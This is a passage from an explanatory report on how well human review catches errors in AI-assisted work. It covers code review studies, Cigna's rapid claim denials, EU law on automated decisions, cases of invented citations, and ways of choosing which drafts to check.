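| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of inline comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The approval rate counts reviews rather than finished pull requests, and most reviews that did not approve were comments with no verdict. The median time from the opening of a pull request to the review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half.

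People who did many reviews count for more in the table. With every reviewer weighted equally, the approval rate rose from 30.5% in the first half to 36.6% in the second. About 52% of reviewers approved more often in the second half, 28% approved less often and 20% did not change.

Yu and colleagues think that habituation under a growing workload fits this pattern best, mainly because comments fell by 22%. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. The researchers argue that reviewers who had simply learned that the code was good would have approved more of it but inspected it just as closely.

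This argument is weak because the number of comments doesn't measure how carefully reviewers inspect code. If the code improved, equally careful reviewers would approve more and comment less, as the study found. The longer delay also doesn't show that reviewers spent less time reading, because the study measured only the total time until the review, most of which was probably waiting.

A simplified example shows how little the approval rate can settle. Suppose reviewers either approve or reject, and at first approve only sound drafts, which make up 27.9% of the total. Approval could rise to about 42% in either of two ways:

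- The share of sound drafts rises to 42%, and reviewers still approve only those.
- The drafts stay the same, but reviewers begin to approve one in five defective ones.

In the first case, every approved draft is sound. In the second, about a third of approved drafts are defective.

The researchers tried to rule out other explanations. The typical pull request stayed about the same size, so reviewers were not simply getting shorter changes, though changes of the same length could still have improved. In the same projects, approval of human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agent-written ones rose. Reviewers therefore probably did not become less strict in general, but the same pattern could appear if agents' code improved and people's did not.

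Their strongest evidence is that approval rose with a reviewer's experience rather than with the date. If better AI models were the whole explanation, the date should have mattered more. But reviewers gain experience as time passes, so the two are hard to separate. A team may also learn to write clearer instructions for its agent and give it more suitable tasks. The code would then improve as the reviewer gained experience, even if the AI model stayed the same.

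The choice of reviewers could also have biased the result. People who kept finding poor code may have stopped using agents before their tenth review, which would have excluded them from the study.

A follow-up study, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), gives a little more support to the view that reviewers stayed attentive. It examined the wording of 10,104 comments from the same group. Reviewers wrote fewer comments over time, but the comments did not become shorter, less technical or less likely to request a specific action. Each person's later comments differed from their earlier ones by more than chance would predict, but not in a common direction, so the reviewers may just have been discussing different code.

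*Habituation at the Gate* states that it has no direct measure of code quality, so its finding that reviewers became more approving doesn't show that they became careless. Researchers could test whether they did by giving code approved early and late in the study to new reviewers who don't know the dates, and counting the defects in each group. At the 655 firms in Chen and Stratton's study, reviews became slower and drew more comments after AI adoption, so scrutiny does not inevitably decline.

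### Fewer comments per line

In October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reported a steeper fall in comments in 2,135 open-source repositories run by AI developers and other organisations. In early 2024, people left 3.96 comments per thousand lines on the pull requests they reviewed. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 1.44 for pull requests with traces of AI use (36% of the earlier rate) and 1.82 for the others (46%).

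Much of that fall comes from longer pull requests. The paper's monthly totals allow a rough calculation:

| | Lines per reviewed pull request | Comments per reviewed pull request |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | about 370 | about 1.4 |
| June 2026, no detected AI use | about 600 | about 1.1 |
| June 2026, detected AI use | about 770 | about 1.1 |

Comments per pull request fell by only about a quarter, close to the 22% fall per review in *Habituation at the Gate*. The line counts include generated files, which people rarely need to read, so the fall in comments per line overstates any loss of attention. But if much of the extra length was code that needed reading, reviewers must have spent longer on each change, read faster or skipped more of the code.

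The two groups received about the same number of comments per pull request in June 2026, so there is no sign here that reviewers paid less attention to a pull request because AI had written it. The second group probably also contains some AI-written code, since many AI tools leave no trace.

The paper quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as writing "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An admission like this is better evidence that code goes unread than a falling comment rate, but it comes from one person.

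### Insurance denials at 1.2 seconds each

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how quickly doctors at the US health insurer Cigna signed off on proposed denials. Cigna's system, PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), checks the patient's diagnosis against a list of diagnoses for which the company considers the treatment appropriate. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, the system proposes a denial and a company doctor signs it. The system uses a fixed list rather than a language model, but the doctor has the same job as someone who approves an AI's proposed decision.

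Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said denying 50 claims took about ten seconds. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February. Working about 40 eight-hour days with no breaks and no other work, the director would have had 9.5 seconds per claim. Reading each patient's file for five minutes would have taken about 10,000 hours, the full working time of 31 doctors over the same period.

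The process did not require the doctors to form a judgement, so automation bias can hardly explain these figures, and a training course on it would not have changed them. According to former employees, the doctors never saw the patients' records. Cigna sent them monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. Alan Muney, who led the team that created the system, told ProPublica that manual review would have meant hiring many more doctors.

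The review times don't show how many denials were wrong, and appeals show little more, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna denied his claim for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An outside doctor then read his medical record and ruled that the test had been necessary.

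Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the system does not deny anyone care because reviews take place after treatment.

### What courts and lawmakers did next

Patients sued Cigna, arguing that its insurance policies promised a decision by a medical director. Cigna replied that medical directors did make the decisions, because they used PxDx. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge ruled that the policy's plain wording does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also found that, if the patients' account is true, doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm.

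That condition matters because at this stage the judge had to assume that the patients' factual claims were correct. He also dismissed part of the case, including the PxDx claims of three patients whose requests had not gone through the system. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denies breaking the law and denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the patients asked on 30 October 2026 to represent a class of 3 million people. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides proposed a timetable under which arguments over that request would continue until March 2027, so a final ruling is some way off.

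WUSF's *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance* (2026) lists Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas among the states that restricted insurers' use of AI in 2025, and several more followed in 2026. Some of the proposed rules would not prevent a rubber stamp. Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight Of Artificial Intelligence In Health Insurance Decisions* (2026) describes an Oklahoma bill that would require a qualified person to review each determination but not to exercise independent judgement, so a doctor who routinely accepted the AI's answer might comply. Utah's law, which takes effect in January 2027, is stricter. According to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026), the person who denies a request on medical grounds must use independent medical judgement and cannot rely solely on a recommendation from another source.

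A law that covers only AI could also miss a system like PxDx, since Cigna says its denial process "is not powered by AI". Indiana avoided this problem in its 2026 law on downcoding, the practice of changing a claim to a cheaper category. Insurers there cannot rely solely on any automated tool to downcode a claim for medical reasons unless a person has first reviewed the patient's medical record. However, WUSF reports that President Donald Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 aimed at overriding most state regulation of AI.

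### When European law recognises human involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based *solely* on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make them only in certain circumstances, such as with the person's explicit consent. Without further rules, a company could avoid these limits by having an employee click "approve".

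The 2018 *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling*, from the EU's national data protection authorities, require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, as does the British guidance described earlier. The reviewer should also consider all relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence over it, the decision still counts as solely automated under the law.

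In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended the protection in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA's scores predict how likely people are to repay a loan, and banks use them when deciding whether to lend. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained the method only in general terms and argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

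The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges were concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

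Under the ruling, the automated part of a process can still fall under Article 22 even if a human makes the final decision. The ruling doesn't set how often a lender must depart from the score to show that it makes its own decisions. Agreement alone is a poor test, because a careful lender with a very accurate score would also follow it almost every time. A lender has a stronger case if it can show what its staff read, what they knew that the score left out, and that they could overrule the score without permission.

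In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber employees' role in deactivating several drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic.

### How to test for a rubber stamp

An organisation can start by comparing how often reviewers reject drafts with how often drafts are defective, which it can estimate by thoroughly checking a random sample before review. If 10% are defective but the reviewer rejects only 2% of drafts, the reviewer catches at most one defective draft in five, even if every rejection is correct. The Los Angeles court was a more extreme case, since it had rejected nothing in the random sample for any of the reasons Worledge and colleagues checked.

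The audit needs a fairly large sample. If it finds 10 defective drafts in 100, the true defect rate could be from about 5% to 18%. If it is 5%, the same reviewer might be catching two in five defective drafts.

A reviewer who rejects drafts at random, like Team B's reviewer in the first example, can still have a matching rejection rate, so the auditor should also compare approved drafts with rejected ones. If defects are equally common in both groups, the review step is a rubber stamp.

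Planting known errors in drafts measures detection more directly. A reviewer who catches none of ten planted errors very probably has a detection rate below about 26%. But one who catches six could have a detection rate anywhere from 26% to 88%, so ten errors are enough to identify a reviewer who is rubber-stamping but not to rank good reviewers. The test should also include drafts without errors, to measure false alarms.

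The result also depends on which errors are planted, because a reviewer who catches misspelt names may still miss omissions. Planting many errors makes errors more common, and the low-prevalence effect suggests that reviewers would then catch a larger share of them than they normally do. That may be a good reason to keep planting errors permanently, but a brief test could make everyday review look better than it is.

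Another test is whether reviewers had enough time to read. At 240 words a minute, a typical adult reading speed, a 1,200-word report takes five minutes. Someone who approves 150 of these in an eight-hour day can't have read them all, because that would take twelve and a half hours. The whole day's work is a better check than how long each document was open, since a reviewer may leave a document open while doing something else.

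An auditor can also ask reviewers to explain what they approved. *Comprehension Audits* proposes this for AI research teams, which would have to answer questions about their work without AI help. If a team cannot adequately explain 25% of its work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one example. If the share is 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. Nobody has yet tried the method at a leading AI company. The paper cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. The prospect of an audit might therefore improve reviews.

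Yu and colleagues suggest flagging reviewers who approve many pull requests in a row. These flags can help in choosing what to audit, but they don't prove carelessness. If 95% of pull requests are sound, a reviewer who makes no mistakes has a 36% chance of approving all of any given 20.

Review speed is just as easy to misread. A reviewer can check a one-line correction in seconds, and the Norwegian radiologists read mammograms quickly without treating the task as a formality. A slow approval may have taken longer because the work waited in a queue, not because the reviewer spent more time on it.

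The 1.2-second average at Cigna is damning because the decision was supposed to depend on a patient's medical record, which nobody can open and read in that time. It might have been enough time to confirm that a claim form included a date of birth.

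## Have extra sign-offs prevented failures in practice?

After a serious failure, organisations often require one more person to approve the work. Software companies did this long before AI wrote any of their code, so they have the longest record of whether it helps.

### Approval from outside the team

Many large companies have a change advisory board, a group of managers and specialists, usually from outside the team that wrote the change, who must approve software changes before release. DORA, a research group at Google that surveys software professionals, found that approval by such a board or by an outside senior manager makes software delivery worse.

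The blog of Kosli, a company that sells tools for automating change controls, quotes more detailed findings from *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Forsgren, Humble and Kim. Teams that needed outside approval released software less often, took longer to get each change into use and recovered more slowly from failures. Their change fail rate, the share of releases that cause a problem and need a fix, was no better or worse than other teams'. In a separate survey described in Forrester's *The New Change Management*, companies that sent every change to a board, however small the risk, had no better failure rates or availability than others.

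These are correlations, and they could hide a real benefit. Suppose only companies with fragile systems have boards, and the boards cut the share of releases that fail from 20% to 15%. If companies with sturdier systems and no board also see 15% of releases fail, a survey will find the same failure rate in both groups, even though the boards prevent a quarter of the failures at the companies that have them.

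Boards can also raise the change fail rate while reducing the number of faults. If each of 20 changes has a 1% chance of causing a failure and the team releases them separately, the fail rate is 1%. A team that has to wait for a monthly meeting may release all 20 together. Even if the board catches a third of the faults, about 12.5% of these larger releases will fail.

The surveys are therefore good evidence that outside approval of every change does not reliably prevent failures, but weak evidence that it catches nothing. Some boards do seem to catch very little. According to High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023), Britain's financial regulator studied about a million changes and found that boards approved more than 90% of the major ones, and that at some firms the board rejected nothing in all of 2019. A board that rejects nothing can help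 only if teams prepare more carefully because they expect questions.

All of these results predate the widespread use of AI coding agents. DORA's 2025 report found that teams that used more AI delivered software faster but less reliably. This strengthens the case for checking changes, but the report compared teams by how much AI they used, so it doesn't show whether outside approval would catch the extra faults. An outside approver who sees only a summary of a change may be even less likely to catch faults if an AI wrote both the change and the summary.

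### Deloitte's invented references

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind its rules for penalising jobseekers. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

In a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released, Deloitte explained that its staff had used AI to complete and format the report's citations and to shorten a summary of a court case before delivering the report. The staff had been trained to compare all AI output with the source materials. According to the letter, they reviewed the output but corrected only some of the errors.

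The department then looked at the footnotes itself. On 1 July 2025, an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 "initial formatting issues", according to emails the department released (DEWR, 2025). Nine were about broken links and three about page numbers. The invented books and articles that later caused the trouble had no links, so someone checking links would have had no reason to stop at them. The timetable allowed one day for the department's comments and one for Deloitte's corrections before delivery on 4 July.

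Business Now credits an academic, Chris Rudge, with finding the errors by cross-checking the citations. On 22 August, a journalist asked the department about them and said a legal scholar had confirmed that two works cited under her name did not exist, according to a second set of documents from DEWR (2025). Five days later, the journalist pointed out an invented quotation from a judge. The corrected report dropped more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes, according to *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025).

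Deloitte's September letter describes a review that missed some errors, but in October its chief executive apologised that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Both accounts may be true, if staff did part of the required review and skipped the rest, but they point to different remedies. If staff looked and missed the errors, they needed a better way of checking. If they skipped a check, adding another would have helped only if somebody made sure it was done.

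At the department's request, Deloitte repaid A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract's value. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reports that by December 2025, the Department of Finance was also reviewing the firm's place on the list of approved government suppliers. The refund figure excludes the time officials spent on the problem.

Officials spent part of that time checking the references one by one. They found a citation to sections that don't exist in the Act governing the system under review. But Deloitte's two documents named different journals for the same article by Terry Carney, and the official marked both citations as accurate.

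Deloitte also carried out a second review, under its Chief Risk Officer, and delivered a corrected report on 26 September. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) had to be corrected again on 3 February 2026. The extra review removed many errors but left others, which may have been minor.

### A court filing that nobody checked

In April 2025, lawyers from the firms Ellis George and K&L Gates filed a ten-page brief for Jacquelyn Lacey in an insurance case against State Farm. About nine of its 27 legal citations were wrong, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. This is the best documented of the three failures because the sanctions order from the federal court for central California (C.D. Cal., 2025) includes sworn statements from three of the lawyers.

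| Lawyer | Work on the brief | Why the lawyer did not check the AI's citations |
|---|---|---|
| Senior partner, Ellis George | Made an outline with AI tools, then commented on the draft and approved it | Assumed that somebody had done a citation check |
| Associate, K&L Gates | Wrote the draft from the outline and checked the cases found in their own research | Believed that the outline's citations had already been checked |
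| Partner, K&L Gates | Made general comments on the draft | Presumed that a check would take place before filing |

An associate at Ellis George also helped with revisions. The senior partner did not tell the K&L Gates lawyers that he had used AI, and they did not ask.

The associate thought someone had checked the citations before the outline arrived, and the K&L Gates partner thought someone would check them before the finished brief was filed. This is an extreme case of the shared responsibility discussed earlier. Nobody had the job of looking up every citation, so a fifth lawyer could easily have also assumed that someone else was doing it.

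Michael Wilner, the retired judge handling the dispute, found the problem when he tried to read some of the cases. He asked the lawyers about two he could not confirm. They removed those two and sent the brief back the same day with about half a dozen AI errors still in it. The K&L Gates partner later said he had expected the problem to be limited to the citations Wilner had asked about.

The three lawyers checked every citation only after Wilner demanded a fuller explanation. Their lists of errors matched closely, although they had compared notes. They could evidently find the errors once they looked, so the original failure had little to do with how hard the errors were to detect.

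Wilner ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 to cover his fees for handling the matter and part of the other side's legal costs. He also threw out the brief and refused the request it supported, so the client lost that dispute. Checking all 27 citations at ten minutes each would have taken four and a half hours.

Wilner wrote that the invented cases had at first persuaded or at least intrigued him, and that he had almost included them in a judicial order.

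### A reading list with no editor

On 18 May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times distributed a summer guide that recommended books that did not exist. A freelance writer had produced the 64-page guide for a content distributor, which sold it to the newspaper (Ragan, *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*). The writer, Marco Buscaglia, told reporters that more than half the listed books were fake and that he had not double-checked the AI's output (Fortune, 2025).

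The distributor was King Features, part of the publisher Hearst. In a statement quoted by Fox 32 Chicago's *Chicago Sun-Times issues response after publication of fake book list*, it said it had a strict policy against using AI to create content. But such a ban can make editors less likely to catch errors, because those who trust it have little reason to look for invented titles.

The newspaper's owner had not reviewed the guide. Its spokesman, Victor Lim, told 404 Media (*Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*) that it had never reviewed inserts from King Features because it assumed a newspaper publisher would have its own editorial process. A fifth of the newspaper's staff had accepted buyouts two months earlier (KPBS, 2025). The buyouts probably made careful editing harder in general, but they can't explain why nobody checked the insert, because the paper would not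 have checked it anyway.

People on social media noticed that the Sun-Times summer reading list credited real authors with books they had not written, according to an Atlantic article quoted in Capitol Fax's *The Atlantic takes a look at the Sun-Times AI fiasco* (2025). King Features fired the writer. Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List. There’s Just One Problem* reports that the Sun-Times did not charge subscribers for that day's premium edition and that the newspaper's owner decided to require its own editors to oversee such material.

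The list passed through Hearst's subsidiary, the Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer, which also carried the guide. But the only review known to have been possible at the Sun-Times never took place. The product appeared to have had several checks when it may have had none. The case is therefore little evidence of how well an editor would have done, though a search for each title would probably have been enough to find the errors.

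### Did Amazon add a sign-off for AI-assisted code?

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that stopped customers from checking out. An internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer pattern of incidents, but someone removed the reference before a meeting about them, according to a Financial Times report described by Fortune (2026).

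The Financial Times also reported that Amazon would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, attributes the plan to an email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's technology. Many people have since cited the plan as an example of a company adding human review of AI's work.

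Amazon denies that the rule exists. It told Rogelberg that junior and mid-level engineers do not need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, and its public statement called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools false. Amazon confirmed that one incident involved an AI tool, but said that none involved AI-written code. An engineer in the incident involving the tool had followed wrong advice that it inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

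Amazon seems to have tightened its controls in another way. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Treadwell announced temporary "controlled friction" for changes to about 335 critical systems, as part of a 90-day safety programme. This does not necessarily contradict Amazon's denial, because a rule for critical systems could apply to every change, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

It's also unclear whether a senior sign-off would have prevented the incident Amazon describes. A senior engineer who knew the wiki was out of date might have stopped the change, but one who relied on the same wiki would probably have approved it. Amazon also blamed its systems for letting one engineer's mistake affect more of the site than it should have. Limiting the damage a single change can do would help even when every reviewer misses the mistake.

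Amazon has published no figures on whether the temporary controls reduced failures. Comparing incident counts before and after would not show whether they did, because companies usually add controls after an unusually bad period, and the next period is likely to be better anyway. Counts also vary by chance. A site that averages one serious incident a month would average three over 90 days. About one time in five, it would have one or none even if nothing had changed, and a company could easily credit its new sign-off for the drop.

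A better test would introduce the extra approval for some systems before others, in random order. The company could then compare failures in systems with and without it over the same weeks, and count the faults the extra approver caught. It would also need to measure the delay, since a rule that sends all AI-assisted work to a few senior engineers creates the kind of queue described earlier.

### Europe's two-person rule

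The EU's AI Act is unusual in requiring a specific number of human checks. Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, which usually means software comparing faces on camera with a database. At least two people must separately verify and confirm a match before an organisation can act on it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority, a requirement similar to the legal test of meaningful human involvement described earlier.

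The rule does not cover software that only confirms that people are who they claim to be, such as a face scan that unlocks a phone. EU or national law can also remove the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum on the grounds that it is disproportionate. Police and border agencies are among the most likely users of this technology, so this exception could exclude many of the cases in which a false match does the most harm.

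The Act's introductory text allows the system's operator to be one of the two people, and suggests that automatically logging both verifications may be enough. A log can prove that two people clicked "confirm", but not that both compared the faces. The Act also doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first one's answer.

Even two careful people will miss some of the same false matches, because the software selects faces that look alike and many of its mistakes will be hard for anyone to spot. As with the hard errors in the earlier calculations, the second person will probably catch fewer of the remaining false matches than the first person's catch rate would suggest.

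The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it until 2 December 2027, along with other requirements for high-risk AI uses of this kind. There is therefore no record yet of how well it works.

### Why known failures can't give a failure rate

Cases like these cannot show that extra approvals do not work, however many people approved each draft, because the errors that reviewers stop seldom become public. If the associate in the Lacey case had looked up the outline's citations and deleted the false ones, there would have been no sanctions order and no news story.

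Databases of AI failures also can't be used to calculate how often review fails, because they don't include how many drafts people reviewed or how many errors they caught. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Lacey case is based on two reports, and the OECD's incident monitor collects its cases from news sources. These collections are still useful for learning how failures happen.

Most published failures could have passed two reviewers even if the second reviewer is very effective. Suppose 10,000 legal briefs contain an invented case, and each reviewer catches 60% of the invented cases that reach them. If 9,000 of the briefs get two independent reviews and 1,000 get one, the results are:

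| | Briefs with an invented case | Share that escapes | Faulty briefs filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |
| Two reviewers | 9,000 | 16% | 1,440 |

When two people review a court brief, the second catches 60% of what the first misses. Even so, nearly four in five of the faulty briefs that reach a court have passed two reviewers, so a journalist who investigated only those briefs might wrongly conclude that a second reviewer makes no difference.

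Reports on individual failures can lead readers to the same mistake. High Scalability's article supports its case against change controls by citing a finding that none of Swedbank's control mechanisms caught the problem behind an outage at the bank. That is true of every outage at a company with controls, because there would have been no outage if a control had caught the problem.

Published cases also over-represent errors that outsiders can detect. The Deloitte report, the Lacey brief and the reading list all contained invented sources, which anyone can discover by searching for them. A government report that left out an important risk, or a brief that overlooked the client's best argument, could do more harm without anyone outside the organisation noticing.

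## Where should checks be placed, and which drafts need more than one?

A check at the end covers a whole piece of work, but by then an early mistake may have spread through it. *Where Must the Human Remain in the Loop?*, by Dhaundiyal, Prasad and colleagues, compares places for expert checks in health technology assessment, which produces evidence reports on whether treatments are worth funding. The study, for a conference in November 2026, used 100 intermediate outputs from an AI-assisted process, such as data taken from trials. Experts found errors in 40 of the outputs and classed 14 as material, the most serious category.

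| Human checks | Errors left | Material errors left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 14 |
| Final review only | 24 | 1 |
| Midpoint review only | 14 | 0 |
| Review at each critical stage | 0 | 0 |

The researchers decided in advance which checkpoint could reasonably catch each type of error, so these figures don't measure how well real reviewers did. The zero in the last row largely reflects those assumptions. If reviewers caught only 60% of the errors assigned to them, about 30 would remain after a final review, 24 after a midpoint review and 16 after a review at each stage. The ranking would be the same, but no arrangement would come close to zero.

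The study also didn't measure how long reviewers spent, so it can't show whether the extra checks were worth the time. All six researchers work for Evalueserve, a company in this business. Even under their assumptions, the final review missed only one material error, so the argument for checking earlier depends mostly on less serious errors and the work of correcting them.

### Early and late checks

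Suppose an AI copies the wrong number of patients from a trial, and ten later tables use that number. Checking the number against the trial report before the AI continues takes five minutes. If someone finds the mistake only at the end, redoing the ten tables takes two hours, at 12 minutes each. The early check saves time on average if the number is wrong in more than about 4% of reports, assuming the check always catches the mistake and someone would otherwise find it at the end.

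If the same error appears in ten tables, a reviewer at the end has ten chances to notice it, but the tables can also look more convincing because they agree with one another. A reviewer who notices the error may correct it in only one table, much as the lawyers in the Lacey case removed only the two citations they had been asked about.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) measured how much time intermediate checks saved. They asked 48 people to supervise simulated AI agents on tasks of 8 to 16 steps, such as filling a shopping cart. On some tasks people checked only at the end, and on others they also checked at intermediate points. When they found an error, the agent redid every step from that point on.

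Intermediate checks cut the average time per task from 265 seconds to 229, or 13.5%. They saved about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late, because there was little left to redo. People spent more time confirming the agent's work, while the agent spent less time repeating steps, so a faster task did not necessarily mean less work for the reviewer. Every comparison included an error, so the experiment doesn't show how much time intermediate checks add when the agent makes no mistakes.

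Errors don't always become harder to fix with time. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, before AI agents wrote code. Issues did not take consistently or substantially more effort to resolve in a later phase. One possible reason is that many faults don't affect later work. For example, a wrong label on a button is as easy to change after six months as after a day.

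An early check is therefore most useful where later work depends on what is being checked. *pAI-Econ-claude* (2026), which describes a system for developing economic theory with AI, recommends human judgement where a late reversal would require the most rework. The system always stops for a researcher to approve the equilibrium concept (the definition of a stable outcome) because every later proof depends on it. Checking for overstated interpretations can wait, because the author can correct them without changing anything else. For a police report, the equivalent check would be to confirm whose voice is whose on the recording before the program writes the narrative.

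### Choosing what to review

Most organisations can't give every draft as many checks as they would like. Suppose a team has 1,000 drafts, 100 of them defective, and time for 1,000 reviews. It knows that 200 drafts are high-risk and that 30% of these have errors, compared with 5% of the other 800. An AI check can flag 80 of the 100 defective drafts but also flags 20 sound ones. Each human check finds 60% of the errors still present.

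| How the team uses its reviewers | Reviews | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| One check on every draft | 1,000 | 60 |
| Two checks on high-risk drafts, one on 600 of the others | 1,000 | 68 |
| One check on flagged drafts only | 100 | 48 |
| Two checks on flagged drafts, one on 800 of the others | 1,000 | 78 |
| One check on a random 10% | 100 | 6 |

Reviewing only flagged drafts catches the most errors per review, but it misses the 20 errors that the AI did not flag. Random sampling catches few errors, but it lets the team estimate how many defective drafts the flags and risk scores miss. Without it, the team can't tell whether a drop in flags means that the drafts have improved or that the AI check has got worse.

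The riskiest draft is not always the best one to review. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking drafts by

chance of an error × ease of correcting it × harm if it escapes ÷ review time.

They tested their method against ranking by risk alone on 720 AI answers, half of them deliberately wrong, with a limit of 144 reviews. Nearly all the answers that either method selected were wrong, but their method selected about 102 wrong answers that a reviewer could correct directly from the evidence, compared with about 43 for ranking by risk alone.

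No people took part in this test. The researchers assumed which types of error were easy to correct, and used closely related assumptions both to rank the answers and to score the result. Their method also left more of the severe errors unreviewed. The method suits a team that has to repair each answer, but a team that can block a dangerous draft should give more weight to risk and harm, even if the error is hard to fix.

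Reviewers can also check only part of each draft. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,408 papers submitted to an AI conference. An AI scored each paper on ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. These scores predicted a paper's average review score almost as well with human judgements added on three well-chosen aspects as with human judgements added on all ten.

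The researchers' rule selects aspects for human review if they affect the outcome and the AI's scores on them don't rise and fall with people's. If an AI's scores are always too high by the same amount, they can be adjusted without a reviewer. However, the researchers used another AI to extract the human judgements from existing reviews, and they predicted the reviewers' scores, not whether the papers were sound.

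### AI flags in a food-aid programme

Choosing the right cases to review could save American states a lot of money. From October 2027, a state will have to pay part of the cost of SNAP, the US food-aid programme, if its overpayments and underpayments add up to 6% or more of benefits. Code for America's *Reducing Payment Error Rates for SNAP* says that reviewing every case isn't feasible and advises states to target the most error-prone parts. Arizona uses data to find high-risk cases for an expert team to review, according to U.S. Digital Response's *What state leaders heard about reducing SNAP payment error rates*.

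In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated three ways of choosing what staff check before a state pays benefits. The simulation covered 27 jurisdictions (states and the District of Columbia) with error rates of at least 6%.

| What staff check | Jurisdictions brought below 6% |
|---|---|
| Cases with the highest risk scores | 25 |
| Only the possible errors that AI flags | 19 |
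| AI flags first, then unflagged cases in order of risk | 26 |

When risk scores alone and the combined approach both reached the target, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much. AI flags alone often missed the target because an AI reading a case file can't detect income from a job the applicant never mentioned.

These results come from a simulation in which no AI read any case files. Chohlas-Wood took errors that auditors had already found and assumed that AI would flag 80% of those visible in the file and that 80% of its flags would be correct.

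The difference in review time depends heavily on how long each check is assumed to take. In the simulation, checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time. Searching one part of a case, such as earned income, takes ten minutes and corrects an error there half the time. Reviewers therefore spend eight minutes on flags for each error they correct, but would spend 20 minutes per corrected error when searching, even if every part they searched contained an error.

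Ten minutes may be too high an estimate. Chohlas-Wood describes one state where experienced caseworkers checked both earned and unearned income in under five minutes, compared with 20 minutes in the simulation. Halving the search time halved the cost ratio, to 3.5. If the ratio kept falling in proportion to search time, the caseworkers' speed would bring it below two, although faster searches may miss more.

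Under the main assumptions, the combined approach would keep its advantage even if risk scores improved. Even if the scores showed exactly which cases contained an error, using them alone would cost three times as much, because staff would still have to find the error within each case.

Flags can also lead staff to stop searching too soon. In the combined approach, staff check only the flagged items in a flagged case, so they miss any other errors there. This is one reason the District of Columbia stayed above 6%. Having staff also search the rest of those cases brought all 27 jurisdictions below the threshold, but it usually cost more.

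### How software teams sort agent-written changes

At Meta, some code changes can now skip human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that applies different rules depending on who or what wrote the change.

| Source of the change | Main conditions for skipping human review |
|---|---|
| Fixed script | People have approved the script as a whole |
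| AI-generated bulk edit | Each change has a low enough risk score and passes an AI check |
| AI agent doing a standard task | The same, and that type of task has caused no incidents in 60 days |
| Person | The author qualifies, the change passes an AI check and stricter tests, and by default its risk score is among the lowest 5% |

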